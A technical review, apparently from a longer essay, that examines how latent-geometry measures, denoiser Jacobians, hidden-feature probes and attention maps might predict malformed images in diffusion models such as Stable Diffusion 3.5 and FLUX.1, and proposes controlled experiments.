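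An easy test would be to measure FLUX.1 [schnell] and [dev] with the same prompts, which would show whether adversarial distillation reduces the drop in a second model family. [schnell] has the same 12 billion parameters as [dev] and generates images in one to four steps after adversarial distillation, according to NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.1-schnell*. Adding Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Large Turbo and TensorArt's model would separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

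### No cutoff has carried over

The ratio LC/PHFE reached an AUROC of 0.816 in the detection test, which used only Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nobody has shown that the ratio works on FLUX.1, or that one cutoff works on both models.

The correlation drops less in FLUX.1, so the signal may be weaker there. If only the correlation changed, the best possible score for a single image would have an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Changes in the typical level of LC or PHFE could raise the AUROC, but Liang and colleagues do not report those levels for FLUX.1.

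Even if the ratio ranked images equally well in both models, the cutoff would probably have to change. Suppose two models are identical except that one stores its latents at half the scale, so that a value of 4 becomes 2. If the measurement starts from the latent, a step of a given size changes the picture twice as much in that model, and PHFE, which is a variance, becomes four times as large. The most sensitive direction turns by the same angle over half the distance, so LC doubles. The ratio LC/PHFE is therefore half as large for the same pictures, and a cutoff of 0.01 in the first model corresponds to 0.005 in the second. The correlations do not change, because the images stay in the same order.

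### Newer models

There appear to be no published tests of LC and PHFE on FLUX.2, Qwen-Image or Z-Image, although all three have open weights. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion parameters. Like its predecessor, it is guidance-distilled. *RT-Lynx* (2026), a study of speeding up such models, describes Qwen-Image as a stack of 60 transformer blocks with about 20 billion parameters. *Z-Image* (2025) introduces a single-stream transformer, which processes text and image tokens together throughout. The Turbo version of Z-Image needs only eight steps.

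Tests are lacking even though image generators do fail. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) counted errors in pictures made from 48 detailed prompts. It recorded 16 geometry artefacts for FLUX.2, 24 for Ideogram 3.0 and 27 for Hunyuan 3.0. For every model in the study, garbled text and faulty geometry were the two most common errors that the model introduced on its own. FLUX.2 also miscounted objects eight times.

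Z-Image would be the most informative model to add, because it is at the far end of the range from separate to shared weights. If the drop appeared there too, the claim that it occurs across transformer designs would be much stronger. But a smaller or larger drop would be as hard to explain as the one in FLUX.1, since Z-Image also has its own training data and method.

### A comparison that would isolate architecture

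To find out whether architecture matters, researchers would need to train the networks themselves and change only the design. Two studies offer good precedents. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compared transformers with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained from scratch with the same autoencoder, text encoder and training settings, on up to 600 million images. Esser and colleagues trained their competing designs on one public dataset, CC12M. They also note that a plain DiT that reads text and image as one sequence is a special case of MMDiT, with one set of weights instead of two.

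That special case suggests an experiment in which researchers would train three networks: one with separate weights in every block, one with shared weights in every block, and one that switches from separate to shared a third of the way through, as FLUX.1 does. Everything else, including the position encoding, would stay the same. Since all three would use the same decoder, any difference in geometry would have to come from the denoising network or the latents it produces.

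*DiT-Air* (2025) notes that separate streams roughly double the parameters in the attention and feed-forward parts of MMDiT. Each token still passes through only one of the two sets, so the amount of computation hardly changes. Because of the extra parameters, a network with separate streams can't match one with shared weights in depth, width and parameter count all at once. The experiment should compare them both at equal depth and width and at equal parameter count, because a difference that appears in only one comparison may be an effect of size.

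Each design also needs several training runs from different random initial weights. If two runs of the same design had drops of 0.20 and 0.33, a similar difference between designs could be due to the initial weights alone. The comparison of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with FLUX.1 has only one trained model of each design, so it cannot measure this variation.

The prompts should come in pairs that differ only in the contradiction, and every network should receive the same prompts and the same starting noise. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) tested how well one can recover the noise behind a generated picture, combining each of 700 prompts with the same ten noise arrays. Some prompts nearly always succeeded, some nearly always failed, and for others the result depended on the noise. These differences show the value of testing every prompt with every noise array. A study with a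 handful of prompts could easily miss one of these groups.

Each network needs about 1,400 independent images per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.15 in Fisher's z. Generating ten images from each of 140 prompts is far better than generating 100 from each of 14. If images from the same prompt have an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the required sample grows by 9 percent in the first design and 99 percent in the second. Subtracting each prompt's average from the measurements would also prevent differences between the prompts' subjects from creating or hiding a correlation.

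Two networks under two conditions give 5,600 images in total. Using the earlier estimate of 126 sampler runs per image, computing LC for all of them would take about 700,000 runs. At five seconds per run, that is 41 days on one processor. Smaller networks and lower resolution would reduce the time considerably.

If people labelled every image as sound or malformed without knowing which network produced it, the researchers could choose a cutoff on one network and test it on another. They could then distil each network to see whether the drop shrinks by the same amount in every design.

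## Why might the same measure behave differently in a U-Net and in a transformer?

Small denoising U-Nets respond most strongly to smooth waves that follow the outlines in the picture, while small diffusion transformers respond most strongly to patterns that look like scattered specks. LC and PHFE both depend on the direction the network is most sensitive to, so they may pick up different content in the two architectures.

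This could limit how far results from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, apply to newer models. It can't explain why the drop in correlation is smaller in FLUX.1 than in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because both are transformers. Liang and colleagues did not measure the drop in a U-Net.

### Denoising as shrinkage

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, studied the Jacobian of the denoiser, the network that estimates the clean picture from a noisy one in a single step. They removed all additive constants from their networks, so the estimate can be written exactly as

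f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

Here y is the noisy picture and the eₖ are the Jacobian's eigenvectors, each a pattern the size of the picture. The term ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of that pattern in y, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the fraction of it that the network keeps. Both the patterns and the fractions change from picture to picture.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and across clean pictures, overall brightness has a variance of 9 and fine speckle has a variance of 0.01. If the noise and the clean pictures both follow bell curves, the best fraction of each pattern to keep is its clean variance divided by its total variance. The denoiser should therefore keep 90 percent of the brightness pattern and about 1 percent of the speckle, because the speckle in the noisy picture is almost all noise.

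For an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy picture y, divided by the noise variance. Its leading eigenvectors are therefore the main ways the finished picture could still vary. Eigenvalues can exceed 1. For example, if a clean value is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the eigenvalue at a noisy value of 0 is 1/0.25 = 4. This is the slope of the steep ramp between clusters that Aithal and colleagues found networks learn imperfectly.

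### Waves in convolutional networks

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs reproduced them. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 generated almost the same new face from the same noise, so they must have learned nearly the same function.

The eigenvectors of a network trained on 100,000 faces were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions, and they became finer as the eigenvalues fell. The researchers call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

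Faces may suit such waves, so the researchers also trained a network on pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and discard the rest. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these patterns, but it also kept several unnecessary waves, which made its denoising worse than the ideal. This is good evidence that the waves come partly from the network. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroyed the relationship between neighbouring pixels, the network performed much worse.

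They suggest that convolution produces the waves and that its interaction with ReLU fits them to the contours, but they have no formal definition of the basis. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) reports similar waves in standard U-Nets and in a simpler sparse-coding model. It traces the waves in the simpler model to recurrent connections with a limited spatial range. Local processing may therefore matter more than convolution itself.

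### Specks in transformers

*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang et al., 2024) compared a U-Net and a DiT that both worked directly on pixels and needed the same amount of computation. The researchers trained each on 10 and on 100,000 images and calculated the Jacobian's eigenvectors.

When the U-Net was trained on 10 images, its leading eigenvectors resembled the picture itself, which is a sign of memorisation, but with 100,000 images they were waves. The DiT's eigenvectors were "random sparse patterns" in both cases, and its eigenvalues changed much less between the two training sets.

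The DiT still learned to generalise. The researchers measured how much better each network denoised its training images than new ones. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, this gap was smaller for the DiT than for the U-Net, and with 100,000 it was small for both. The missing waves therefore do not indicate a worse model, and the researchers could not tell from the DiT's eigenvectors whether it had memorised its data.

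An and colleagues propose that DiTs generalise through local attention. They found that attention concentrated more on nearby positions as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 to 100,000 images. They then restricted attention in the first six of 12 layers to local windows, ranging from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 positions. For a DiT trained on 10,000 CelebA faces, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 9.7 to 8.5. Placing the same windows in the last six layers instead raised the FID to 18.1. With 100,000 images, windows in the early layers made little difference or slightly worsened the FID.

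Locality in the early layers therefore seems to help when data are scarce, but the experiment does not explain the specks. Testing whether a DiT with local windows develops waves would show whether locality accounts for the difference between the two sets of eigenvectors.

I would also be cautious about assuming that the specks appear in large latent models. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, studied SiT, a family of transformers that generate ImageNet pictures in a latent space. They moved noisy latents along the leading eigenvectors and decoded the new predictions. In the larger models, the pictures changed in meaningful ways, which is hard to explain with random specks. An and colleagues used small models on 32 × 32 images, so size or the latent space may explain the difference.

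### A preference that exists before training

Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, look for one description that covers both U-Nets and transformers. They feed a fixed input to a million untrained copies of a network with different random weights, multiply each output by its transpose, and average the results. The eigenvectors of this average matrix show which output patterns the architecture favours before training.

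For a U-Net, the eigenvectors were waves. When the researchers used noisy versions of a photograph as input, the waves followed the photograph's shapes, much as they did in the trained networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. This similarity strengthens the case that the architecture causes the waves. A DiT produced no waves, and many of its eigenvalues were identical.

The eigenvalues repeat because a transformer's last layer applies the same random weights to every token, so on average no pattern within a patch has an advantage over any other. Floros and colleagues prove that the number of distinct eigenvalues can't exceed the number of tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 4,096 image tokens for a latent of 262,144 numbers, so if its last layer began with random weights of this kind, every eigenvalue would occur at least 64 times.

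Floros and colleagues conjecture that a network learns data more easily when the data vary along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Their tests on 16 × 16 images that varied along a single direction supported this for both architectures. They used only U-Nets for real images. Many samples from a U-Net trained on handwritten digits contained no digit. Rotating the data into the directions the conjecture favours substantially improved the samples. A model's failure rate can therefore depend on how well its architecture suits the data, even when the prompts or subjects are ordinary.

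The experiments were small, and Floros and colleagues make no claims about large commercial models. Their matrix is also not a Jacobian, so the finding of repeated eigenvalues doesn't apply directly to the Jacobian that Liang and colleagues measured.

### What the leading direction might pick up

PHFE measures fine detail in the change image, so it would be much higher for specks than for broad waves. Suppose two change images of 32 × 32 pixels both have length 1, but one is a wave that completes a single cycle across the image and the other is a single changed pixel. The Laplacian multiplies the wave by about 0.038, so the squared values of the result sum to about 0.0015. For the single pixel, they sum to 20, because the response is 4 at the centre and 1 at each of four neighbours. The single pixel's PHFE is therefore about 13,500 times as high as the wave's, although the total change is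 the same.

A difference in typical PHFE would shift the ratio LC/PHFE and any cutoff based on it, but would not by itself change the correlation between LC and PHFE.

LC could also be higher in a transformer without any contradiction in the prompt. If two specks in different places have nearly equal eigenvalues, a small change in the latent can change which is larger. The leading direction then turns by 90 degrees, because specks that do not overlap are at right angles. It turns much less when it is a wave that shifts slightly along a contour.

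The eigenvalues also vary in size between models, even within one architecture. Graikos and colleagues compared the ten largest eigenvalues in three models that used the same autoencoder: SiT-S, the bigger SiT-XL, and a SiT-XL trained with REPA, a method that aligns its hidden features with those of an image-recognition network. The eigenvalues were larger in the models with better FID, especially in the early and middle denoising steps, and guidance widened the differences.

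Graikos and colleagues then trained small models with a penalty that increases the response along useful directions. In a toy dataset of separate clusters, fewer samples fell between the clusters, which is consistent with the network having learned a steeper transition between them. On ImageNet, combining this penalty with one on random directions improved SiT-S's FID from 59.8 to 52.4. High sensitivity can indicate a better model, so comparing raw sensitivity between two models is a poor way to tell which will fail more often.

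### From one step to the whole sampler

These studies measured a single denoising step, while Liang and colleagues calculated LS and LC for a generator with its default number of sampling steps, so any link between the two sets of results is an inference.

For a flow model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, the relation for one step is simple. If J is the denoiser's Jacobian, a step of size Δ from noise level t has the Jacobian

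(1 − Δ/t)·I + (Δ/t)·J

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unchanged. With 50 equal steps, the step at t = 0.5 gives 0.96·I + 0.04·J. It shrinks a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0 to 96 percent of its size and enlarges one with an eigenvalue of 10 by 36 percent. One step therefore keeps the denoiser's patterns but weakens the contrast between them.

The Jacobian of the whole sampler is the product of the matrices for all the steps. The effect of the leading pattern compounds if the pattern stays the same throughout, but the effects can cancel if it changes. Suppose one step stretches the array horizontally by a factor of three and the next stretches it vertically by the same factor. Each step has a clear leading direction, but the two-step map has no leading direction because it stretches both directions equally.

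Liang and colleagues' V₁ is a mixture of random directions, so it would look like neither a wave nor a speck. But when the Jacobian acts on V₁, the patterns with the largest singular values still dominate the result. I would therefore expect an architectural difference to show up more clearly in PHFE, which measures that result, than in the direction of V₁.

A good test would be to train a U-Net and a DiT on latents from the same autoencoder, then calculate the leading directions for one step and for the whole sampler. The comparison would still need care, because the networks would also differ in parameter count and in how easily they train. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes controlled comparisons of architectures as "delicate" and studies only U-Nets for that reason.

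### The autoencoder as a second cause

The early Stable Diffusion models and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also use different autoencoders. Even an ideal denoiser would have a different Jacobian in each latent space, because each autoencoder changes the shape of the data differently.

Gu, Mardani and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry*, analyse this through the smallest possible average denoising error. For a latent with k numbers and a noise variance of τ, the rate at which this error grows with τ is

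k − 2τ·FI + τ²·FIR

The Fisher information (FI) is the average squared length of the score, and the Fisher information rate (FIR) measures how sharply the score changes from point to point. For an ideal denoiser, the whole expression equals the average of Σ λₖ², where λₖ are the eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian. If the data lie on a straight line in a plane, the eigenvalues at low noise are 1 and 0, so the expression equals 1.

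Gu and colleagues identify three ways in which an encoder can change this geometry:

- **Dimensional compression** removes directions. On flat data, shrinking D numbers to d lowers τ²·FIR by exactly D − d, because each removed direction contained only noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses a 512 × 512 picture by a factor of 48, whereas Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder compresses by a factor of 12.
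- **Tangential distortion** stretches the surface of realistic pictures unevenly. If the encoder lengthens changes in lighting by 22 percent and shortens changes in pose by 29 percent, the most sensitive direction in the latent could switch from pose to lighting.
- **Injected curvature** bends a surface that was flat. In a toy experiment, the researchers rolled a flat sheet of data into part of a cylinder. At low noise, the difference in FIR between the original and encoded data grew roughly in proportion to the bending.

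The surface of real pictures is itself curved, which adds another term. The bounds for curved data apply only locally and assume a smooth encoder, so they explain how an autoencoder can change the measurements but don't predict how much Stable Diffusion's autoencoder changes them.

The researchers also compared five ImageNet generators built on similar transformers. JiT works directly on pixels, and the other four work in latent spaces. Of those four, RAE and RAEv2 had the FI and FIR curves closest to JiT's and the best FIDs, at 2.4 each. REPA-E scored 3.5 and SiT 7.9, and both had lower curves. This suggests that the choice of latent space changes the geometry even when the type of network is similar. But the models also differ in training, and the researchers calculated FI and FIR from the trained networks, so the curves reflect both the shape of the latent space and how well each network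 learned it.

The autoencoder affects both studies of Stable Diffusion. Humayun and colleagues mostly measured the decoder, so their results depend on it directly. Liang and colleagues' interpolation test measures distances between final latents, so an encoder that stretches latent space unevenly could lengthen a path even if the pictures along it changed at the same rate.

### Flipping the hidden state

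Architecture also affects how a disturbance spreads through a network. Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) tested this in *When Geometry Aligns* by mirroring a network's hidden activations during training. They used horizontal, vertical and two diagonal reflections, which belong to the dihedral group, the set of rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself.

The researchers distinguish consistent flips from inconsistent ones. In a U-Net, flipping both sets of features that meet at a skip connection keeps them aligned, but flipping only one set combines features from the left side of the picture with features from the right. In a transformer, the same problem arises when a flip affects only some of the attention heads, the parallel units whose outputs each layer combines.

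Their main experiment fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 500 photographs of cats and dogs. It compared seven training modes: no flips, two kinds of consistent flip, the same two applied to only half the batches, and two kinds of inconsistent flip. Each ran for 5,000 steps with three random seeds. The researchers measured the denoising error, how much the hidden features changed after the flip was undone, how widely the features' activity spread across the picture, and how far the centre of that activity moved.

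Consistent flips in half the batches gave the best balance between stable features and low denoising error. Across 105,000 generated images, these two modes had competitive FID and similar diversity. Part of the gain in stability follows from the design, because training with aligned flips teaches the network to handle them, and two of the three feature measures test how well it does so.

The evidence for transformers is much more limited. Mirroring inputs or hidden states raised the accuracy of an image classifier from 92.3 to 93.2 percent. For DiTs, the researchers used only synthetic attention patterns, in which flipping the output alone shifted and distorted the response. They argue that such errors could build up over denoising steps, but they did not measure this in a trained DiT.

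The study therefore supports only the claim that misalignment can enter a U-Net through its skip connections and a transformer through its attention heads. It did not test impossible prompts or malformed pictures, so we don't know whether either kind of misalignment occurs when a generator draws an extra finger.

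## Do hidden features and attention maps predict failure more reliably?

A small network trained on a generator's hidden features or attention maps can predict automatic quality scores after about a fifth of the sampling steps. This works in both U-Nets and transformers, and a network trained on one generator often works on another. Nobody has shown that a cutoff on LC/PHFE transfers in this way. But the quality scores come from other models, and the tests mostly use ordinary prompts. No published study shows that these methods can distinguish malformed images of flying penguins from well-drawn ones.

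### Predicting a score from a fifth of the steps

People often generate several pictures from one prompt and keep the best. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) presents Probe-Select, a method for ending the generation of weaker candidates early.

The sampler runs the first 20 percent of its steps as usual. The program then copies the activations of one layer: the third upsampling block in Stable Diffusion 2, block 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, or block 28 in 3.5 Large. The researchers chose these layers by inspecting pictures of the activations. Outlines and layout appear early in these layers and change slowly, even while the latent is still mostly noise.

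The program reduces the activations to a 48 × 48 grid with 48 numbers at each position. A small network, the probe, uses this grid and the time step to predict how the finished picture will score. For scores that depend on the prompt, it also uses an encoding of the prompt.

To train the probes, Guo and colleagues generated five pictures for each of 100,000 COCO captions with every generator, and rated the finished pictures with eight automatic scorers. They trained a separate probe for each scorer to rank pictures in the same order as the scorer. Each probe also learns to match its summary of a picture to the right prompt. Without this second training goal, the probe's correlation with one scorer, ImageReward, fell from 0.99 to 0.66 on FLUX.1 [dev].

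The table shows Spearman correlations between the prediction at 20 percent and the final score.

| Generator | ImageReward | BLIP-ITM | PickScore | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

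ImageReward and PickScore imitate human preferences, BLIP-ITM and CLIPScore estimate how well the picture matches the prompt, and the aesthetic score rates general appeal. The results are very similar for the U-Net and the three transformers. Reading the hidden layer works much better than decoding the model's current guess at the finished picture and scoring that. With BLIP-ITM, scoring the decoded guess reached a correlation of only about 0.52.

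If the program starts N pictures, stops at a fraction η of the steps and finishes only the best K, the cost relative to finishing all of them is

η + (1 − η) · K/N

For one picture out of five, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36, a reduction of 64 percent. But the method takes 1.8 times as much compute as generating a single picture and accepting it.

### Ranking prompts and ranking seeds

The correlations appear to pool pictures from all captions, so they are an imperfect guide to choosing between seeds. Suppose three pictures of an apple score 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, and three pictures of dancers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A predictor that ranks every apple picture above every dancer picture, but reverses the order within each prompt, still has a rank correlation of 0.54, even though it would pick the worst picture for both prompts.

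The probe can learn from the prompt encoding which captions usually score badly, but this probably doesn't fully explain its accuracy. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the correlation with ImageReward was only 0.29 after 5 percent of the steps, when the prompt was already available. It rose to 0.78 at 10 percent and 0.99 at 20 percent, so the features seem to gain a lot of relevant information over those steps.

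A stricter test is to have the probe choose between seeds for one caption and see whether the final pictures improve, because knowing which captions are easy does not help there. Guo and colleagues report two such results for FLUX.1 that are hard to reconcile. In their main test, choosing one picture out of five raised the average ImageReward from 0.92 to 1.79. In a separate test on 1,000 captions, the average was 0.95 without selection, but only about 1.36 when choosing one out of ten and about 1.45 when choosing one out of a hundred. A useful probe should do at least as well with ten candidates as with five, and the similar averages without selection suggest that the captions in the two tests were about equally easy.

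The lower figures seem more believable. On four other collections of prompts, selection raised ImageReward by 0.26 to 0.47, close to the 0.41 gain from ten candidates and far below the 0.87 in the main test. Even the smaller gain is useful, and it shows that the hidden features contain information about individual pictures. The four collections include GenEval, but Guo and colleagues report only averages, so the results do not show how the probe handles impossible requests.

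### Finding attention maps inside FLUX

*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts quality from attention instead. In a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion XL, cross-attention directly provides a map of the image positions linked to each word. For MMDiT models and FLUX, the program takes the joint-attention weights that connect a word's token to the image tokens and arranges them by position. With 4,096 image tokens, each word gets a 64 × 64 map.

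When the model draws an object well, the object's attention map usually has a compact bright area early in the process. In one failed example, the prompt asked for building blocks in a playroom, but the map for "building blocks" was spread thinly across the picture and no blocks appeared. In counting errors, attention tended to collapse onto one region when the model drew too few objects, and the map often broke into several weak spots when it drew too many. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often a diffuse map leads to a good picture.

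The probe is a small convolutional network that predicts ImageReward from maps taken at step 5 of 25. It uses the last ten encoder blocks in Stable Diffusion XL and ten consecutive middle blocks in FLUX. The researchers trained it on 15,000 COCO captions and tested it on another 5,000.

| Generator | Spearman, step 5 | AUROC, step 5 | Spearman, step 10 | AUROC, step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
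| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The AUROCs look better than the 0.816 for LC/PHFE, but they measure something else. Cui and colleagues split the test pictures at the median score and call the lower half low quality. Half the pictures therefore count as bad by definition, even if nearly all of them are sound. If predictions and scores both follow bell curves with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of r, a median split gives

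AUROC = ½ + (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2)

For FLUX at step 5, the correlation r is 0.75, and the formula converts this to an AUROC of 0.86, close to the published 0.88. The AUROC therefore mostly repeats the information in the correlation and adds little evidence about detecting failures.

The researchers also deliberately selected test pictures with a wide range of scores, which raises a correlation even if the probe's errors stay the same size. For example, if the errors vary as much as the scores do, the correlation is 0.71. Doubling the spread of the scores raises it to 0.89.

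Seed selection is again a stricter test, and Diffusion Probe did poorly on it with FLUX. Choosing one of ten seeds raised ImageReward only from 1.02 to 1.06, about a tenth of the gain Probe-Select achieved with ten FLUX seeds. The captions and settings differ, but a gap this large suggests that Diffusion Probe's correlation on FLUX comes mainly from differences between prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL, ImageReward rose more, from 0.71 to 0.82.

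The probe cuts the time needed to choose from ten candidates from 147 seconds to about 43. One prediction takes 0.05 seconds, while generating a full picture takes 14.7 seconds.

### The scorers make mistakes too

A probe that learns to reproduce ImageReward's scores also learns its mistakes. If ImageReward gives a beautiful six-fingered hand a high score, a perfect probe will predict that score. The correlation of 0.99 therefore measures agreement with ImageReward, and the probe could still miss many malformed hands.

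Cui and colleagues also compared their probe with human preferences. They report 74 percent agreement in the text but between 76 and 83.5 percent in a table, depending on the prompts and the number of steps. All of these figures are clearly above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two pictures. But people can prefer a picture for its lighting or composition, so agreement with their preferences doesn't show that the probe detects broken anatomy.

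Earlier work on attention maps predicted a more clearly defined failure. *Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection* (2024) describes a network that predicts whether a requested object will be missing. The researchers made nearly 10,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2, using prompts of the form "A {animal} and a {object}" that combined 75 animals with 12 objects. An object detector, OWLv2, labeled the pictures. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the approach to 45,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and combines the attention maps with the model's early predictions of the finished picture.

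An image that omits a requested object fails to follow the prompt, whatever its quality score. The detector can miss a badly drawn object or accept something that only resembles it, and it passes a picture with both requested objects even if the animal has five legs. These methods therefore address a different failure from the broken structure that Liang and colleagues say they detect from latent geometry.

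### Sudden changes in deep layers

*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents DUNE, a method that needs no training. Like the trajectory variance filter of Aithal and colleagues, DUNE builds on the observation that faulty regions tend to change abruptly during denoising. It looks for those changes in hidden activations rather than in the predicted picture, and only during the first 40 percent of denoising.

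At each step, the program divides the activations by the noise level and compares every value with its running average:

Δ = log |current value / running average|

If the running average is 1, a new value of 3 gives a Δ of 1.10 and a new value of 1.1 gives a Δ of 0.10. The program flags the 10 percent of values with the highest Δ. In U-Nets it shrinks them, and in transformers it moves them part of the way back to the running average.

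The ratio can be large for a small change when the average is close to zero. A change from 0.01 to 0.05 gives a Δ of 1.61, which is higher than the Δ for a change from 1 to 3, although the first change is 50 times smaller. Some of the flagged values may therefore be unimportant.

DUNE measures the bottleneck of a U-Net, or self-attention three-quarters of the way through a transformer. Lim and colleagues argue that both places contain less noise. For instance, if attention averages 100 tokens with equal weight and independent noise, the noise falls to a tenth of its original size. The convolutions that shrink the array on the way to the bottleneck can have a similar effect.

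The choice of layer matters a great deal in transformers. The researchers tested DUNE at five of the 28 layers in PixArt-Σ, a transformer. Without DUNE, the FID was 28.75, where lower is better. Applying it at layer 21 lowered the FID to 27.80, but layer 14 raised it to 28.95, and layers 1, 7 and 28 raised it to between 30.14 and 32.68. A rule based on relative depth therefore needs testing on each new architecture.

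The effect on anatomical errors also differed sharply between the two kinds of network. The table shows results (lower is better) from HADM, an automatic detector of faults such as extra fingers and distorted joints, on 5,000 pictures per model.

| Generator | Network | HADM, before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | 0.227 → 0.074 | 67% |
| LCM | U-Net | 0.152 → 0.052 | 66% |
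| Kandinsky 3 | U-Net | 0.250 → 0.095 | 62% |
| PixArt-Σ | Transformer | 0.316 → 0.254 | 20% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Transformer | 0.294 → 0.283 | 4% |

DUNE also corrects abrupt changes more gently in transformers, moving the flagged values only 5 percent of the way to the average in PixArt-Σ and 15 percent in Hunyuan-DiT. It is therefore too early to conclude that these changes matter less in transformers.

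The large reductions in U-Nets make a link between these hidden values and anatomical errors plausible, but the researchers give no HADM result for an important control, in which they weakened a random 10 percent of values in Stable Diffusion XL. This raised the FID slightly, from 18.86 to 18.92, while DUNE lowered it to 18.75. If random weakening also removed most of the errors, perhaps by simplifying the figures, the abrupt changes would not explain them.

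DUNE flags 10 percent of the values in every picture, including good ones, so it does not give a picture a warning score. In an example without visible errors, the flagged values were spread evenly over the picture instead of concentrated in one region. The degree to which flagged values cluster might therefore work as a score, but Lim and colleagues did not test this. They measured DUNE's performance on COCO prompts. They also showed that it can clean up a picture from an unusual prompt, "cat snake", but did not measure its performance on such prompts separately.

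### Does each generator need its own probe?

Training a new probe for every generator would require making 500,000 pictures each time if done as Guo and colleagues did, which would take about 85 days on one processor at 14.7 seconds per picture. Reusing a probe seems to avoid most of this work. When they applied a probe trained on one generator to another, the correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 on the original generator. The three lowest correlations, from 0.86 to 0.89, were all between Stable Diffusion 2 and one of the transformers. Among Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Large and FLUX.1, the correlation stayed at 0.95 or above.

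Transfer this good is surprising. The 48 numbers at each position are principal components, the combinations of channels that vary most. If the program calculates them separately for each generator, the seventh component in Stable Diffusion 3.5 could represent something unrelated to the seventh in FLUX.1. The prompt encoding might explain some of the transfer, since it can be the same across generators. Repeating the test between seeds for a single caption would show how much of the image information carries over.

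It is clearer why attention maps might transfer between generators, because a map that links the word "bird" to part of a picture means much the same in any of them. Cui and colleagues applied a probe trained on FLUX to Stable Diffusion XL without retraining. It reached a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.73 and 0.86 for Stable Diffusion XL in their main table. The resolutions differed, so the change of model may not explain all of the small drop.

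DUNE has no probe to transfer, but Lim and colleagues chose its correction strength separately for each generator, so the method is not fully automatic on a new one.

None of these transfer tests checks whether a probe trained on ordinary prompts works on impossible ones. A probe may work on a new generator because the two generators draw COCO captions similarly, yet fail on a prompt for a flying penguin in the generator it was trained on.

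### Judging the finished picture instead

A developer can also ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to describe the finished picture. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) base a score called PUNC on this method in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*. PUNC doesn't need access to the generator's activations, so an internal signal is worth its extra complexity only if it is available earlier, takes less compute or is more accurate.

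PUNC compares the description with the prompt. One version finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both, and divides its length by the number of words in the prompt. For the prompt "a penguin flying above snowy mountains" and the description "a penguin standing on snowy ground", the shared series is "a penguin snowy", so the result is 3/6, or 0.5. A low value means that much of the prompt is missing from the description.

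Franchi and colleagues did test OOD prompts, but theirs describe unfamiliar kinds of image rather than impossible scenes. They wrote the prompts from microscope images, remote-sensing images and close-ups of textures, which they consider rare in the training data. The table gives PUNC's AUROCs for distinguishing these prompts from ordinary ones.

| Generator | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
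|---|---|---|---|
| SDXS | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

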